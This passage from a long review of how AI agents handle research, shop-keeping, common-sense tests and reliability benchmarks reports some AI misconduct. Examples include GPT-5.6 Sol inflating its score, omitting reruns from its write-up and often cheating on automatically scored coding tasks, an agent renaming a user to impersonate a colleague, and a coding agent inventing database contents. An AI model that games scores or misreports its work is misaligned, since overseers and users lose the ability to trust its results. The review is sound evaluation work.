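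Each agent could also send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds and raised many of the faults that the experts later found. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this partly to poor prioritisation, because the agents gave similar weight to the serious and minor faults listed in the reviews.

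Another run on the alarm question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's harness, had most of the same problems. Sol found a real dataset in which conditions had changed, but it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for developing the best one.

The study covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and the reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Bias could have lowered the scores, but it doesn't explain why an agent concluded from a few failed signals that no signal could work.

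More recent models have not closed the gap in ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that six models attempted tasks from Epoch AI's own work and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's general index of capabilities.

### Running a shop

Unlike a research project, which ends with a paper, running a shop requires continual decisions as customers, stock and prices change. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude's instructions were to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office messaging system.

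Profit is a measurable goal, but it shows only slowly whether a decision was good and doesn't show which of many decisions caused a loss. Claude lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost. It also gave discounts to Anthropic's employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claude announced it would end the discounts, but it resumed them within days.

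In the second phase, reported in December 2025, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. It also added a customer database and better tools for research and stock control, and installed machines in New York and London. According to Anthropic, weeks with a loss largely disappeared as the phase went on. One of the most useful changes was a procedure that made Claude check prices and delivery times before answering requests for new products.

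Anthropic appointed a second Claude agent as chief executive. This agent reduced the number of discounts, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. A manager built on the same model is likely to share the shopkeeper's weaknesses, just as programs written by separate teams can contain the same errors. Both agents favored a contract to buy onions later at a price fixed in advance, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans trading in onion futures. The Decoder concluded that the shop was now profitable but still open to manipulation and prone to legal errors.

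The improvement shows that an agent can run a modest business in changing circumstances, at least with friendly customers and people nearby to correct it. But Anthropic changed the models, tools and procedures together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The people who wrote the procedure had also already worked out which facts Claude was neglecting. Anthropic has since replaced the models used in both phases, and newer ones may need less of this help.

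### Missing judgement or missing rewards

The best evidence that models lack judgement, rather than information, is how the research agents dealt with criticism. They had time, money and a list of their papers' main faults, yet they didn't recognise which faults called for a new approach. Similarly, Claude knew that nearly all the shop's customers were employees, but this changed its discount policy only briefly.

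Even so, Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about the cause. Some attribute it to a lack of creativity, and others think the agents became stuck on an early conclusion. The design may have contributed, because it required the agents to produce a paper and gave them no way to report failure.

The idea that training has rewarded the wrong things fits the pattern of successes better. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a program can easily supply one when an answer is either right or wrong. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* gives this as one reason for AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Five years ago, an OpenAI model scored 55 per cent on a test of simple arithmetic problems, while children aged 9 to 12 scored 60. In the research projects, the agents did well at engineering, where a program either runs or crashes, and badly at deciding what the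 experiments had shown.

GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour also fits. In Epoch's test, which had a numerical target, Sol inflated its score and left the reruns out of its write-up. In Kirgis and colleagues' test, which had no such target, Sol registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. Sol also cheated often on software tasks with automatic scoring. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that METR, an independent evaluator, could not settle on how long a task Sol could complete. The estimate was 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours with it counted as success. A model that has learned to satisfy a scoring program would behave like this, although one run of each research test is weak evidence.

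Other findings fit this explanation poorly. Both of Opus 4.8's papers broke the conference's nine-page limit, which a program can easily check. The agents also forgot instructions about how long to explore and misjudged how much time remained. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents lost track of instructions as the harness summarised their long histories. This looks more like a weakness in handling long projects than a lack of judgement or suitable rewards, and better memory might fix it.

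If rewards are the main problem, developers need an automatic judge good enough to train against. Kirgis and colleagues see some promise here, because their AI reviewer criticised the papers better than the agents could write them. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. In the formula for an imperfect judge, b may be low, but the study doesn't measure a. The reviewer was also too lenient, mostly giving a weak rejection where the experts gave a firm one. An outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight. A model trained against such a judge might learn to get high scores from it instead of doing better research.

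The two explanations are compatible, since training on checkable tasks may be why models lack judgement. Developers could test whether better rewards are enough by training one copy of a model on experts' verdicts about research in several fields and giving another the same amount of practice on checkable tasks. Experts in an unrelated field would grade the work of both without knowing which copy produced it. If the copy trained on verdicts did no better in that field, it would probably have learned the tastes of particular judges.

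Human judgments are an unreliable guide. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. People agree even less reliably about everyday social norms, so a developer who wanted to reward a robot for leaving parcels with the right neighbours would first have to decide whose judgment to use.

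## How much common sense do current systems have?

Researchers have usually tested machines for common sense by asking questions that people find easy. Models scored about as well as people on most of these tests within a few years, and researchers then disagreed about whether the models had acquired common sense or had learned to pass without it. The tests of 2026 include trickier questions and everyday errands, and models do much better on the errands than on the questions.

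### The councilmen and the demonstrators

The best-known test uses pairs of sentences like these, based on an example that the computer scientist Terry Winograd published in 1972:

- The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence.
- The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they advocated violence.

*The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) proposed an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. The proposed test is made of pairs of sentences such as "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence" and "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they advocated violence." The system has to work out that "they" means the councilmen in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second. Grammar allows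 either reading of both sentences. A reader chooses the right one by knowing that councils issue permits, that officials want to prevent violence, and that they would refuse a permit to people who call for it.

Some simple strategies fail when sentences are tested in pairs. A program that always picks the first group, or otherwise ignores the word that changes, gets exactly one sentence in each pair right. It scores 50 per cent if the tester marks each sentence separately, and zero if the tester requires both answers in a pair to be right. It is harder to stop programs from relying on word associations. Levesque and his co-authors warned against a sentence in which a racing car passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since a program could answer correctly only because "racing car" and "fast" often occur together.

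In the 2016 Winograd Schema Challenge, the best program answered 58 per cent of the questions correctly. By 2019, language models given further training on similar sentences scored above 90 per cent. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2023) accepted that machines had passed the test, but not that they had acquired common sense. The test's designers used it as a proxy for common sense, and a machine can pass it without having that ability.

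Later experiments gave some support to this doubt. Lee (2024), in *Does AI understand common sense?*, describes how Ke Shen, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, took RoBERTa, a language model trained on one common-sense test, and found that it performed significantly worse on others. Shen also replaced the correct answer to each question with another wrong one. A model that understood the questions should have rated all the options about equally low, but the models Shen tested still clearly preferred one.

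RoBERTa is a small model from 2019. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) reports that newer models are close to human level on most of the older common-sense tests. This may be partly because the questions from published tests, and many imitations of them, end up in training data. The format also makes the problem easier than it is in life, because the question includes the relevant fact. The sentence about the councilmen mentions violence, but the delivery robot has to notice for itself that the paint matters.

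### Should you walk to the car wash?

Early in 2026 people began asking chatbots whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The company Opper put the question to 53 models. According to Mediafax's *Testul de logică pe care-l pică aproape toate modelele de Inteligență Artificială*, 42 recommended walking at the first attempt. Two of the 11 correct answers rested on the claim that walking burns calories and that producing the extra food pollutes more than driving 50 metres, so at most nine models were right for the right reason.

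Opper also put the question to about 10,000 people, and roughly three in ten said they would walk, so the answer is less obvious than it looks. Chris Hay, a scientist quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, said that the models that failed were typically small or had their "thinking" switched off.

The wording around the question strongly affects the answer. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of six conditions. With the question alone, the model never answered correctly. When the instructions made it describe the situation and the task before answering, it was right 17 times. Adding details about the user's car and where it was parked produced only 6 right answers.

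A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model was right 100 times out of 100 when given only the same kind of step-by-step instructions. When the researcher placed those instructions inside longer prompts like those companies use in their products, it was right 0 times out of 20 with one prompt and 6 times out of 20 with another. The model could work out that the car had to be there, but whether it did so depended on text unrelated to cars. Agents usually work under long instructions from their harness, so a test with a short prompt may overstate how reliable they will be in use.

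A single famous question soon loses its value as a test, because people publish the answer and later models train on it. Tang wrote 100 questions of 20 types. In one, somebody's internet connection is down, and the model must say whether to search online for a remedy or call the provider. In another, a boat needs repairs, and the model must say whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking did best of the eight models tested, answering correctly 80.3 per cent of the time. It answered 74 per cent of the questions correctly every time Tang asked them (the paper gives the number of repetitions as ten in one place and three in another).

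GPT-4o, released in 2024, got 39.7 per cent of its answers right, and GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, got 70.7 per cent. Extended thinking raised scores by only about 3 percentage points overall and lowered them on some types of question. Every model got the same three questions wrong on every attempt. Tang regards these as shared blind spots, but the study has no formal human baseline, so they may simply be bad questions.

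Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built a harder test, SaliTrap, from 1,145 requests for help with plans that can't work. Each request contains numbers that can lead the model to start calculating. Users want to carry water in a slotted spoon, use a lighter 50 metres under water, prevent yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today, or pay with a photograph of banknotes. A model passes only if it points out the flaw and doesn't supply the plan anyway. Of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing on 54.8 per cent of the requests. GPT-5.5 passed on 45.5 per cent, and eight of the others passed on fewer than 30 per cent.

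These rates don't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues selected requests that had already caused a strong model to fail. The study is more informative about why models fail. Models failed more often on requests that contained more numbers. Some models also noticed the flaw in a plan but went along with it. GLM-5.1 did this on 44 per cent of requests, and noticed the flaw and refused on 27 per cent.

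Wu and colleagues retested four of the models on the cases in which they had noticed the flaw but still complied. When the researchers pointed out the flaw, or asked about the fact on its own, without the plan, the models answered correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge and that the framing of the task suppresses it. This is convincing for those cases, but in all of them the model had already shown that it knew about the flaw. It is less clear what the models knew when they raised no objection.

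Two models also avoided many more traps when the researchers told them to check whether a plan was feasible before working on it. This instruction is general, so its writer doesn't have to foresee specific traps such as slotted spoons. Making the models state a formal verdict on feasibility worked less well, perhaps because they sometimes wrote the verdict and then ignored it.

Neither Tang nor Wu and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Fable models, which are more capable than any model in their studies. Each company's newer models mostly did better than its older ones. On SaliTrap, for example, Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 by 10 points and GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 4. The newest models probably miss fewer of these questions, though a high score on the car-wash question would now prove little.

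### Everyday errands

OpenAI's *LifeVal*, a benchmark announced on 2 November 2026, measures how well models do everyday errands, such as finding a nursery place for a child. Park (2026) reports in *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* that, to choose the tasks, OpenAI began with surveys of how people spend their days, then asked 3,995 people which activities they would most like an assistant to help with. The final set has 169 tasks, including a food-assistance application in Texas and a search for a home in a Pennsylvania county.

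About 100 users wrote tasks, the personal details they would give the model, and the criteria for a good result, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. OpenAI required evidence that the users knew what a right answer looked like. For example, someone proposing a financial planning task should have worked with a financial adviser for several years.

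The tasks call for a good deal of unstated knowledge. As IT之家's *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准* explains, a list of kindergartens is not enough, because the model has to narrow it down by location, budget, commute and the family's needs. OpenAI's models improved quickly at first and then slowed down:

| Model | Released | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 49.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 73.0 |
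| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 77.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 80.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 80.6 |

OpenAI calculates the score by averaging a model's reward over several attempts at each task, then averaging over the 169 tasks. A model could therefore score 80 by doing four-fifths of the tasks perfectly and getting nothing for the rest, or by doing every task four-fifths as well as the user wanted. The difference matters because a partly finished meal plan is still useful, but a benefits office may reject an incomplete application.

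Astra scored 93.1 per cent on finding a kindergarten after a move, 98 per cent on organising volunteers before a flood and 90.4 per cent on planning meals for a parent with diabetes. These scores are all well above its average, so it must have done much worse on some other tasks.

凤凰网's *今天，OpenAI发布AGI新标准！价值1.7万亿美元，接管全球80亿人类* (2026) reports that OpenAI also released a 16-page paper on the benchmark. When IT之家 covered the benchmark the day after the announcement, outsiders did not have the full set of tasks, the scoring code or the margins of error, so they could not check the results or compare other companies' models. Without margins of error, nobody can tell whether the last gain of 0.6 points is real. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 scored 82.6 per cent and Astra 82.5, although an attempt with Astra cost about twice as much.

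The rise from 49.3 to 80.6 per cent in nine months is still large. It is good evidence that models have become more useful for ordinary errands, but weaker evidence about their common sense. OpenAI trained its models specifically to use browsers, computers and connected services during this period, so part of the gain may come from operating websites better. OpenAI also used LifeVal to decide what to improve. Because the benchmark tests errands that OpenAI had in mind, it is a poor guide to how the models would handle one that nobody had considered.

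### Objects, videos and homes

Psychologists test what babies know about objects by showing them impossible events, such as a toy that vanishes behind a screen, and timing how long they stare. Researchers adapted the method for video models by showing a model two nearly identical clips, one possible and one impossible, and measuring how far each departs from the model's predictions. The model is right if the impossible clip produces the larger error, so random guessing would score 50 per cent on average.

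V-JEPA, the predecessor of the V-JEPA 2 model that Meta later tried in robot arms, got 98 per cent right on IntPhys, a test of intuitive physics (Garrido et al., *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, 2025). It did so although nobody had built in the idea that objects persist. But on *IntPhys 2* (2025), a harder test with more complex scenes, most models scored close to 50 per cent, while people were almost always right. Both tests covered the same sort of knowledge, such as that objects don't pass through one another, so V-JEPA's high score probably depended on the simpler scenes in the first.

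Models that generate video have a related weakness. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), Motamed and colleagues filmed real events, such as objects falling or liquids spreading, showed models the beginning of each recording, and compared the models' continuations with the rest. On a scale where 100 is the similarity between two recordings of the same event, the best model scored about 30. How realistic a model's videos looked was unrelated to how well they obeyed physics. These models are all more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

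Robots have had some success in unfamiliar homes, mostly with short tasks. *OK-Robot* (2024) combined existing vision, navigation and grasping software in a robot that fetched objects in 10 homes. It succeeded in 58.5 per cent of attempts, and in about 82 per cent where there was little clutter. *Robot Utility Models* (2024) reported an average success rate of 90 per cent in new places for five simple skills, such as opening drawers and picking up paper bags. In these tests, a language model checked the result and triggered another attempt if necessary.

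In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence introduced π0.5, a robot control model trained partly on data from robots in about 100 homes. Robots using it put dishes in the sink and clothes in the laundry basket in homes that were not in the training data, but they made mistakes both in choosing what to do and in moving. Longer chores were much harder. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, which tested systems on 50 household chores in simulated homes, the winning team earned 26 per cent of the available score, even with partial credit for unfinished chores.

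A robot that drops a cup may understand cups but have a poor gripper, so these rates measure common sense only indirectly. General-purpose models have similar trouble when they control a machine. Hi-News.ru's *Впервые нейросети посадили за руль настоящего автомобиля. Доехала только одна* (2026) reports on an experiment in which four of them tried to drive a Toyota Corolla very slowly around a course of cones in an empty car park, with a person at the wheel in case of trouble. GPT-6 Astra reached the finish, but Claude Fable 5.1, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not, although all four could presumably have explained that a driver should avoid the cones.

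### Whose common sense?

Most of these tests mark answers against what the designer considers obvious. Whiting and Watts (2024), in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, examined how much people actually share. They collected judgements from 2,046 people on 4,407 claims, asking each person whether a claim was true and whether most other people would agree with it. A person's score combines two shares:

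√(consensus × awareness)

Consensus is how often the person agrees with the majority, and awareness is how often the person correctly predicts what the majority thinks. Somebody who agrees with the majority on 81 per cent of claims and correctly predicts its view on 64 per cent scores √(0.81 × 0.64), or 0.72. People score higher if they know when their own opinion is unusual.

People agreed most on plainly worded, factual claims about the everyday physical world. Scores varied little with age and gender, but people who were good at reading others' feelings scored higher. Few people shared any large set of beliefs, which can happen even when every claim is popular. If 90 per cent of people accept each of 20 claims, and opinions on different claims are independent, only 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent, accept all 20.

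Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) applied the method to language models in *Empirically evaluating commonsense intelligence in large language models with large-scale human judgments*, treating each model as one more person answering the survey. Most models scored below the median person, and smaller open-weight models compared surprisingly well with the large commercial ones. The researchers also used each model to simulate a population, and the claims on which the simulated people agreed only modestly matched those on which real people agreed.

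These models are now old, and a low score is hard to interpret because the majority is sometimes mistaken, and a model that has learned to be accurate then loses marks for disagreeing. Awareness would help the delivery robot more than consensus, since the robot needs to predict whether people will mind finding a parcel at reception, whatever its own view. Even then, it is the views of people in its own building that matter. LifeVal avoids part of this difficulty by letting the person who wants the errand done write the criteria.

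Because people disagree about manners and fairness, a single score on those questions is doubtful. But they agree much more about physical facts, such as how slotted spoons and wet paint behave, so human disagreement doesn't excuse every failure by an AI system.

### Davis and Marcus's case, nearly two years later

Davis and Marcus argued around the start of 2025 that AI still lacked common sense. Part of their evidence was TheAgentCompany, a test of 175 office tasks on which the best model succeeded 24 per cent of the time. One agent wrote plain text into a file whose name ended in ".docx", without inferring that its boss wanted a Word document. Another asked whom it should meet next, received a name, and stopped without contacting that person. A third could not find a colleague in the chat program, so it renamed another user to match that colleague's name.

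Davis and Marcus predicted that agents would not work well until AI made major progress in common sense, which might require researchers to rethink their whole approach. Most of this is now out of date. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task. Scores on different tests are not directly comparable, but agents now do a great deal of useful work. Davis and Marcus could reply that the models must have made major progress in common sense. If so, that progress came mainly from further training of language models, an approach they had considered inadequate.

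They also complained that developers can fix any one mistake but new ones keep appearing, which is still true. Models got the car-wash question wrong more than a year later, and SaliTrap easily generated hundreds of further examples. The mistakes have changed, though. In 2024 agents failed at routine office work, whereas many recent examples come from people who searched for questions that would cause failures. There have also been more failures like that of the agent that renamed a colleague. For example, a coding agent made up a database's contents instead of storing them.

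Their doubts about video generators have held up too, at least for the models of 2025. Sora, the OpenAI model they criticised, scored about 10 out of 100 in Motamed and colleagues' comparison with real events. They object more generally to physical simulation, which they argue works well only when the task is to make a prediction, the physical model and the measurements are accurate, and a precise answer is useful. The delivery robot has no such measurements of the stairs, and it only needs to predict that it would leave tracks, not their exact depth.

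Davis and Marcus's examples of failures have held up better than their explanation. They thought that models lacked a real understanding of objects and space, but Wu and colleagues found that models often had the relevant knowledge and did not apply it. That is still a lack of common sense by Brachman and Levesque's definition, which requires people or machines to use what they know, but it needs a different remedy. More facts about cars would not have helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 much, whereas telling it to state the task before answering usually helped.

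## Does reliability follow from capability?

When instructed to describe the task first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the car-wash question correctly 17 times out of 20. It could clearly work out the answer, but someone who asked only once still had about a 1 in 7 chance of getting bad advice. If greater capability alone makes models reliable, safety engineers can relax many of their limits. Otherwise, developers have to measure reliability separately and work on it directly. The results from 2026 support both views, partly because "capability" can mean a model's best performance or its average performance.

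### Once in k attempts, or every time

Testers who run each task k times can report two figures. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of the k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the share on which all k succeed. Suppose a robot completes a particular delivery with probability p, and its attempts are independent. Then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

If a robot has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding on each of five independent attempts, it has a 99.97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once but only a 33 per cent chance of succeeding all five times.

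Pass@k is the right measure when bad attempts can be discarded, as Lean discards faulty proofs, but not when an attempt has lasting effects, as when a robot leaves tracks on the stairs. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate other software through long chains of requests, makes the same point about actions with side effects, such as sending a payment, which an agent can't undo by trying again.

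Across a set of tasks, the gap between pass@3 and pass^3 also shows whether a robot fails at the same tasks each time. A robot that always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the rest scores 50 per cent on both. One that succeeds half the time at every task scores 87.5 per cent on pass@3 and 12.5 per cent on pass^3.

### How small errors compound

Long tasks make small error rates matter. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing 100 steps is

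0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

At 99.9 per cent reliability per step, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. A 99 per cent chance requires 99.99 per cent reliability per step.

*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) measured the effect in terminal tasks made of successive segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 88 per cent of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74 per cent. Over six segments, Sonnet completed 47 per cent of runs and GLM completed 16 per cent. The segment rates are geometric means, so they necessarily multiply to roughly those totals. The result therefore shows how much a modest gap in segment pass rates widens over a long task, but it does not show that the segments fail independently.

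The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. An agent that gets 99 per cent of steps right and corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes does as well as one that gets 99.9 per cent right and corrects none. It completes 100 steps about 90 per cent of the time. One way capability can produce reliability is by letting an agent recover from errors that would end a weaker agent's run. In the altered terminals, the better models more often worked out why a command had failed.

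METR, the evaluator that struggled to score GPT-5.6 Sol, measures capability by the length of task a model can complete. It times skilled people on software tasks and estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time, known as the 50 per cent time horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times in five. If a model ran the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, the 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of the other:

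ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

The gap was wider in METR's first results, from March 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour at a 50 per cent success rate and about 15 minutes at 80 per cent. One likely reason is that tasks that take people the same amount of time can vary greatly in difficulty for a model.

When cheating counts as failure, Sol's horizon is 11.3 hours. Ratios like these would imply an 80 per cent horizon of around three hours, although that is an extrapolation. The horizon is much shorter at higher standards of reliability. If Sol's risk of failure were the same in every minute, it would reach 99.9 per cent reliability only on tasks of about one minute.

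### Three attempts at an everyday task

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant for four people or replying to a clinic. They based the tasks on more than 10 million requests that users of personal assistants had agreed to share. The agent works in a folder of files (the median is 188), some of them outdated or contradictory. Twelve models attempted each task in five harnesses, three times at each of three levels of reasoning effort. With one combination of model and harness left out, this made 53,100 runs. On most tasks, a run passes only if it meets every criterion on a list, typically seven or eight.

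GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 62.5 per cent of single attempts. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in three would be 1 − 0.375³, or 94.7 per cent, and the chance of three successes would be 0.625³, or 24.4 per cent. The actual results were very different:

| Result of three attempts by GPT-6 Astra | Observed (%) | Independent attempts, equal difficulty (%) |
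|---|---|---|
| Three successes | 48.8 | 24.4 |
| Mixed | 26.3 | 70.3 |
| Three failures | 24.9 | 5.3 |
| At least one success | 75.1 | 94.7 |

About two-thirds of Astra's failed attempts were on tasks that it failed all three times. Trying again rarely helps with these, but an owner can at least learn not to give the agent those tasks. The remaining third were on tasks that Astra completed on another attempt under the same settings, which is a reliability problem in the ordinary sense.

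One failure recurred across models and harnesses. A user's child had to be picked up from school between 3:45 and 4:10 pm, and the agent's plan had to keep the pick-up covered, with a backup arranged in time. If it couldn't, the user was not to take a work call. The plan failed this requirement in 422 of 531 runs (79.5 per cent). An answer that didn't mention the pick-up also failed, so Koc and colleagues caution that criteria like this one partly measure completeness. But a plan that omits the pick-up is still a bad plan. This is the same kind of lapse as ignoring the wet paint, and repeated attempts mostly reproduce it.

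Other failures were less serious. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 runs chose the right restaurant but only 152 passed, mainly because 331 did not name all the files behind the decision. When the researchers rescored the benchmark without the criteria about naming sources and handling outdated information, Astra's success rate per attempt rose to 74.7 per cent.

The grading also added some inconsistency. A language model graded 90 of the 100 tasks, and when the researchers had it grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, it gave six of them both a pass and a fail. Inconsistent grading lowers pass^3 even if the agent's work is equally good each time, so the figure of 48.8 per cent probably understates how often Astra did useful work in all three attempts.

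Across models, consistent success mostly rose with average success:

| Model | Single attempts passed (%) | Three successes in three (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5 | 48.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9 | 47.0 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4 | 26.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0 | 29.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.9 | 18.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8 | 8.5 |

The two models in the middle are an exception. Meta's Muse Wonder Full had a slightly higher average than Claude Opus 5.5 but succeeded three times in a row less often, so a buyer who looked only at the average would pick the less reliable model.

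The choice of harness mattered much less than in the ARC-AGI-3 games. The harnesses' average scores ranged only from 42.9 to 45.2 per cent. But the choice can still matter for a particular model: GPT-6.1 Sol passed 64.7 per cent of attempts in one harness and 53.2 per cent in another.

Safety was only loosely related to capability. Gemini 4 Carbon's success rate was less than 4 percentage points below Astra's, but it failed a safety criterion in 15.8 per cent of the runs that left any files to grade, compared with 9.1 per cent for Astra. Across all models, 26,151 runs met every correctness criterion, but about a tenth of these failed a safety criterion, for example by revealing private information in a reply.

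### Questions that almost anyone can answer

If unreliability came only from difficulty, it should disappear on easy questions. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this by giving 18 models the 544 elementary prompts in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published on 24 November 2026. The prompts form 136 families, each with four closely related versions of a question. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

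In the test described in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026), the five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of prompts correctly on a single attempt. They passed every family of related prompts when one success was enough, but between 80.5 and 92.4 per cent of families when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and related versions. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score.

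The differences were much larger among weaker models. Kelly and colleagues compared 12 models in detail, four each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. All 12 passed at least 98.5 per cent of families on best-of-four scoring, which requires only one success, but their scores for consistent success ranged from 18.6 to 92.4 per cent.

A model that succeeds once in four attempts may not have the ability in any useful sense, though. A question about mugs has only a few plausible answers, and a model that couldn't detect the steam and guessed among four numbers would be right at least once in four attempts 68 per cent of the time. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers concerned visual perception, and longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. Some of what the benchmark counts as unreliability is therefore probably poor visual perception, which better image training could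 fix.

The questions are also unusual because the researchers, who wrote them in May and June 2026, kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts. They also wanted failures that would look absurd to an ordinary person. The top score therefore means that the best model still fails on roughly 1 in 13 families of questions chosen because models had gotten them wrong, not 1 in 13 easy questions, as Rojas reads it. The failure rate for everyday easy questions must be lower.

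Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models made significant progress on the benchmark over the previous six months. This progress and the smaller models' poor scores suggest that reliability on simple questions improves with capability. It has not yet reached the level people expect of a calculator.

### Two years of progress in twelve measures

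Rabanser and colleagues carried out the most systematic comparison of capability and reliability. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on two sets of tasks. The first set was 165 of the questions in GAIA, which require an assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. The second was 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, in which an agent deals with an airline's customers and changes their bookings in a database. The researchers left out the other 24 because earlier work had found errors in them.

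Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent, and changed the format of the data that tools returned. They combined the results into twelve measures in four groups:

| Dimension | What it measures | Change over 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs | Little improvement |
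| Robustness | Whether performance survives failing tools, changed formats and reworded instructions | Already near the maximum for tools and formats. Rewording still hurts many models, with modest gains in the newest |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results and separates successes from failures | Calibration improved noticeably. Separating successes from failures improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
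| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are | Fewer violations. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common |

Overall reliability, which averages the first three dimensions, improved only slightly over the 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's results page, reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were clearly more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. The group suggests that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier.

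The scores need some care, starting with the formula for consistent outcomes, (2p − 1)². A task on which the agent succeeds four times in five scores

(2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36

and one on which it succeeds three times in five scores 0.04. A task on which it always fails scores 1. (The preprint's formula had given zero to every task with mixed results, until readers pointed out the mistake.) An agent that progresses from never managing a task to managing it four times in five therefore drops from 1 to 0.36, becoming more useful and less consistent at the same time.

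In the tracker's table, the most accurate agent, at 80.0 per cent, has a consistency score of 0.77, while an agent with an accuracy of only 27.6 per cent has 0.76. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. Agents also took similar kinds of action from run to run, but in different orders. Both points plausibly explain varied behaviour, but some of the small models' consistency must come from failing the same tasks every time.

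The overall score rises from 0.69 for the least accurate agent to 0.85 for the most accurate. About four-fifths of that difference comes from predictability, which the researchers measure as 1 minus the average squared gap between an agent's confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that always reports 100 per cent confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. Part of the improvement may therefore reflect higher accuracy, even though the researchers intended their measures to be independent of it.

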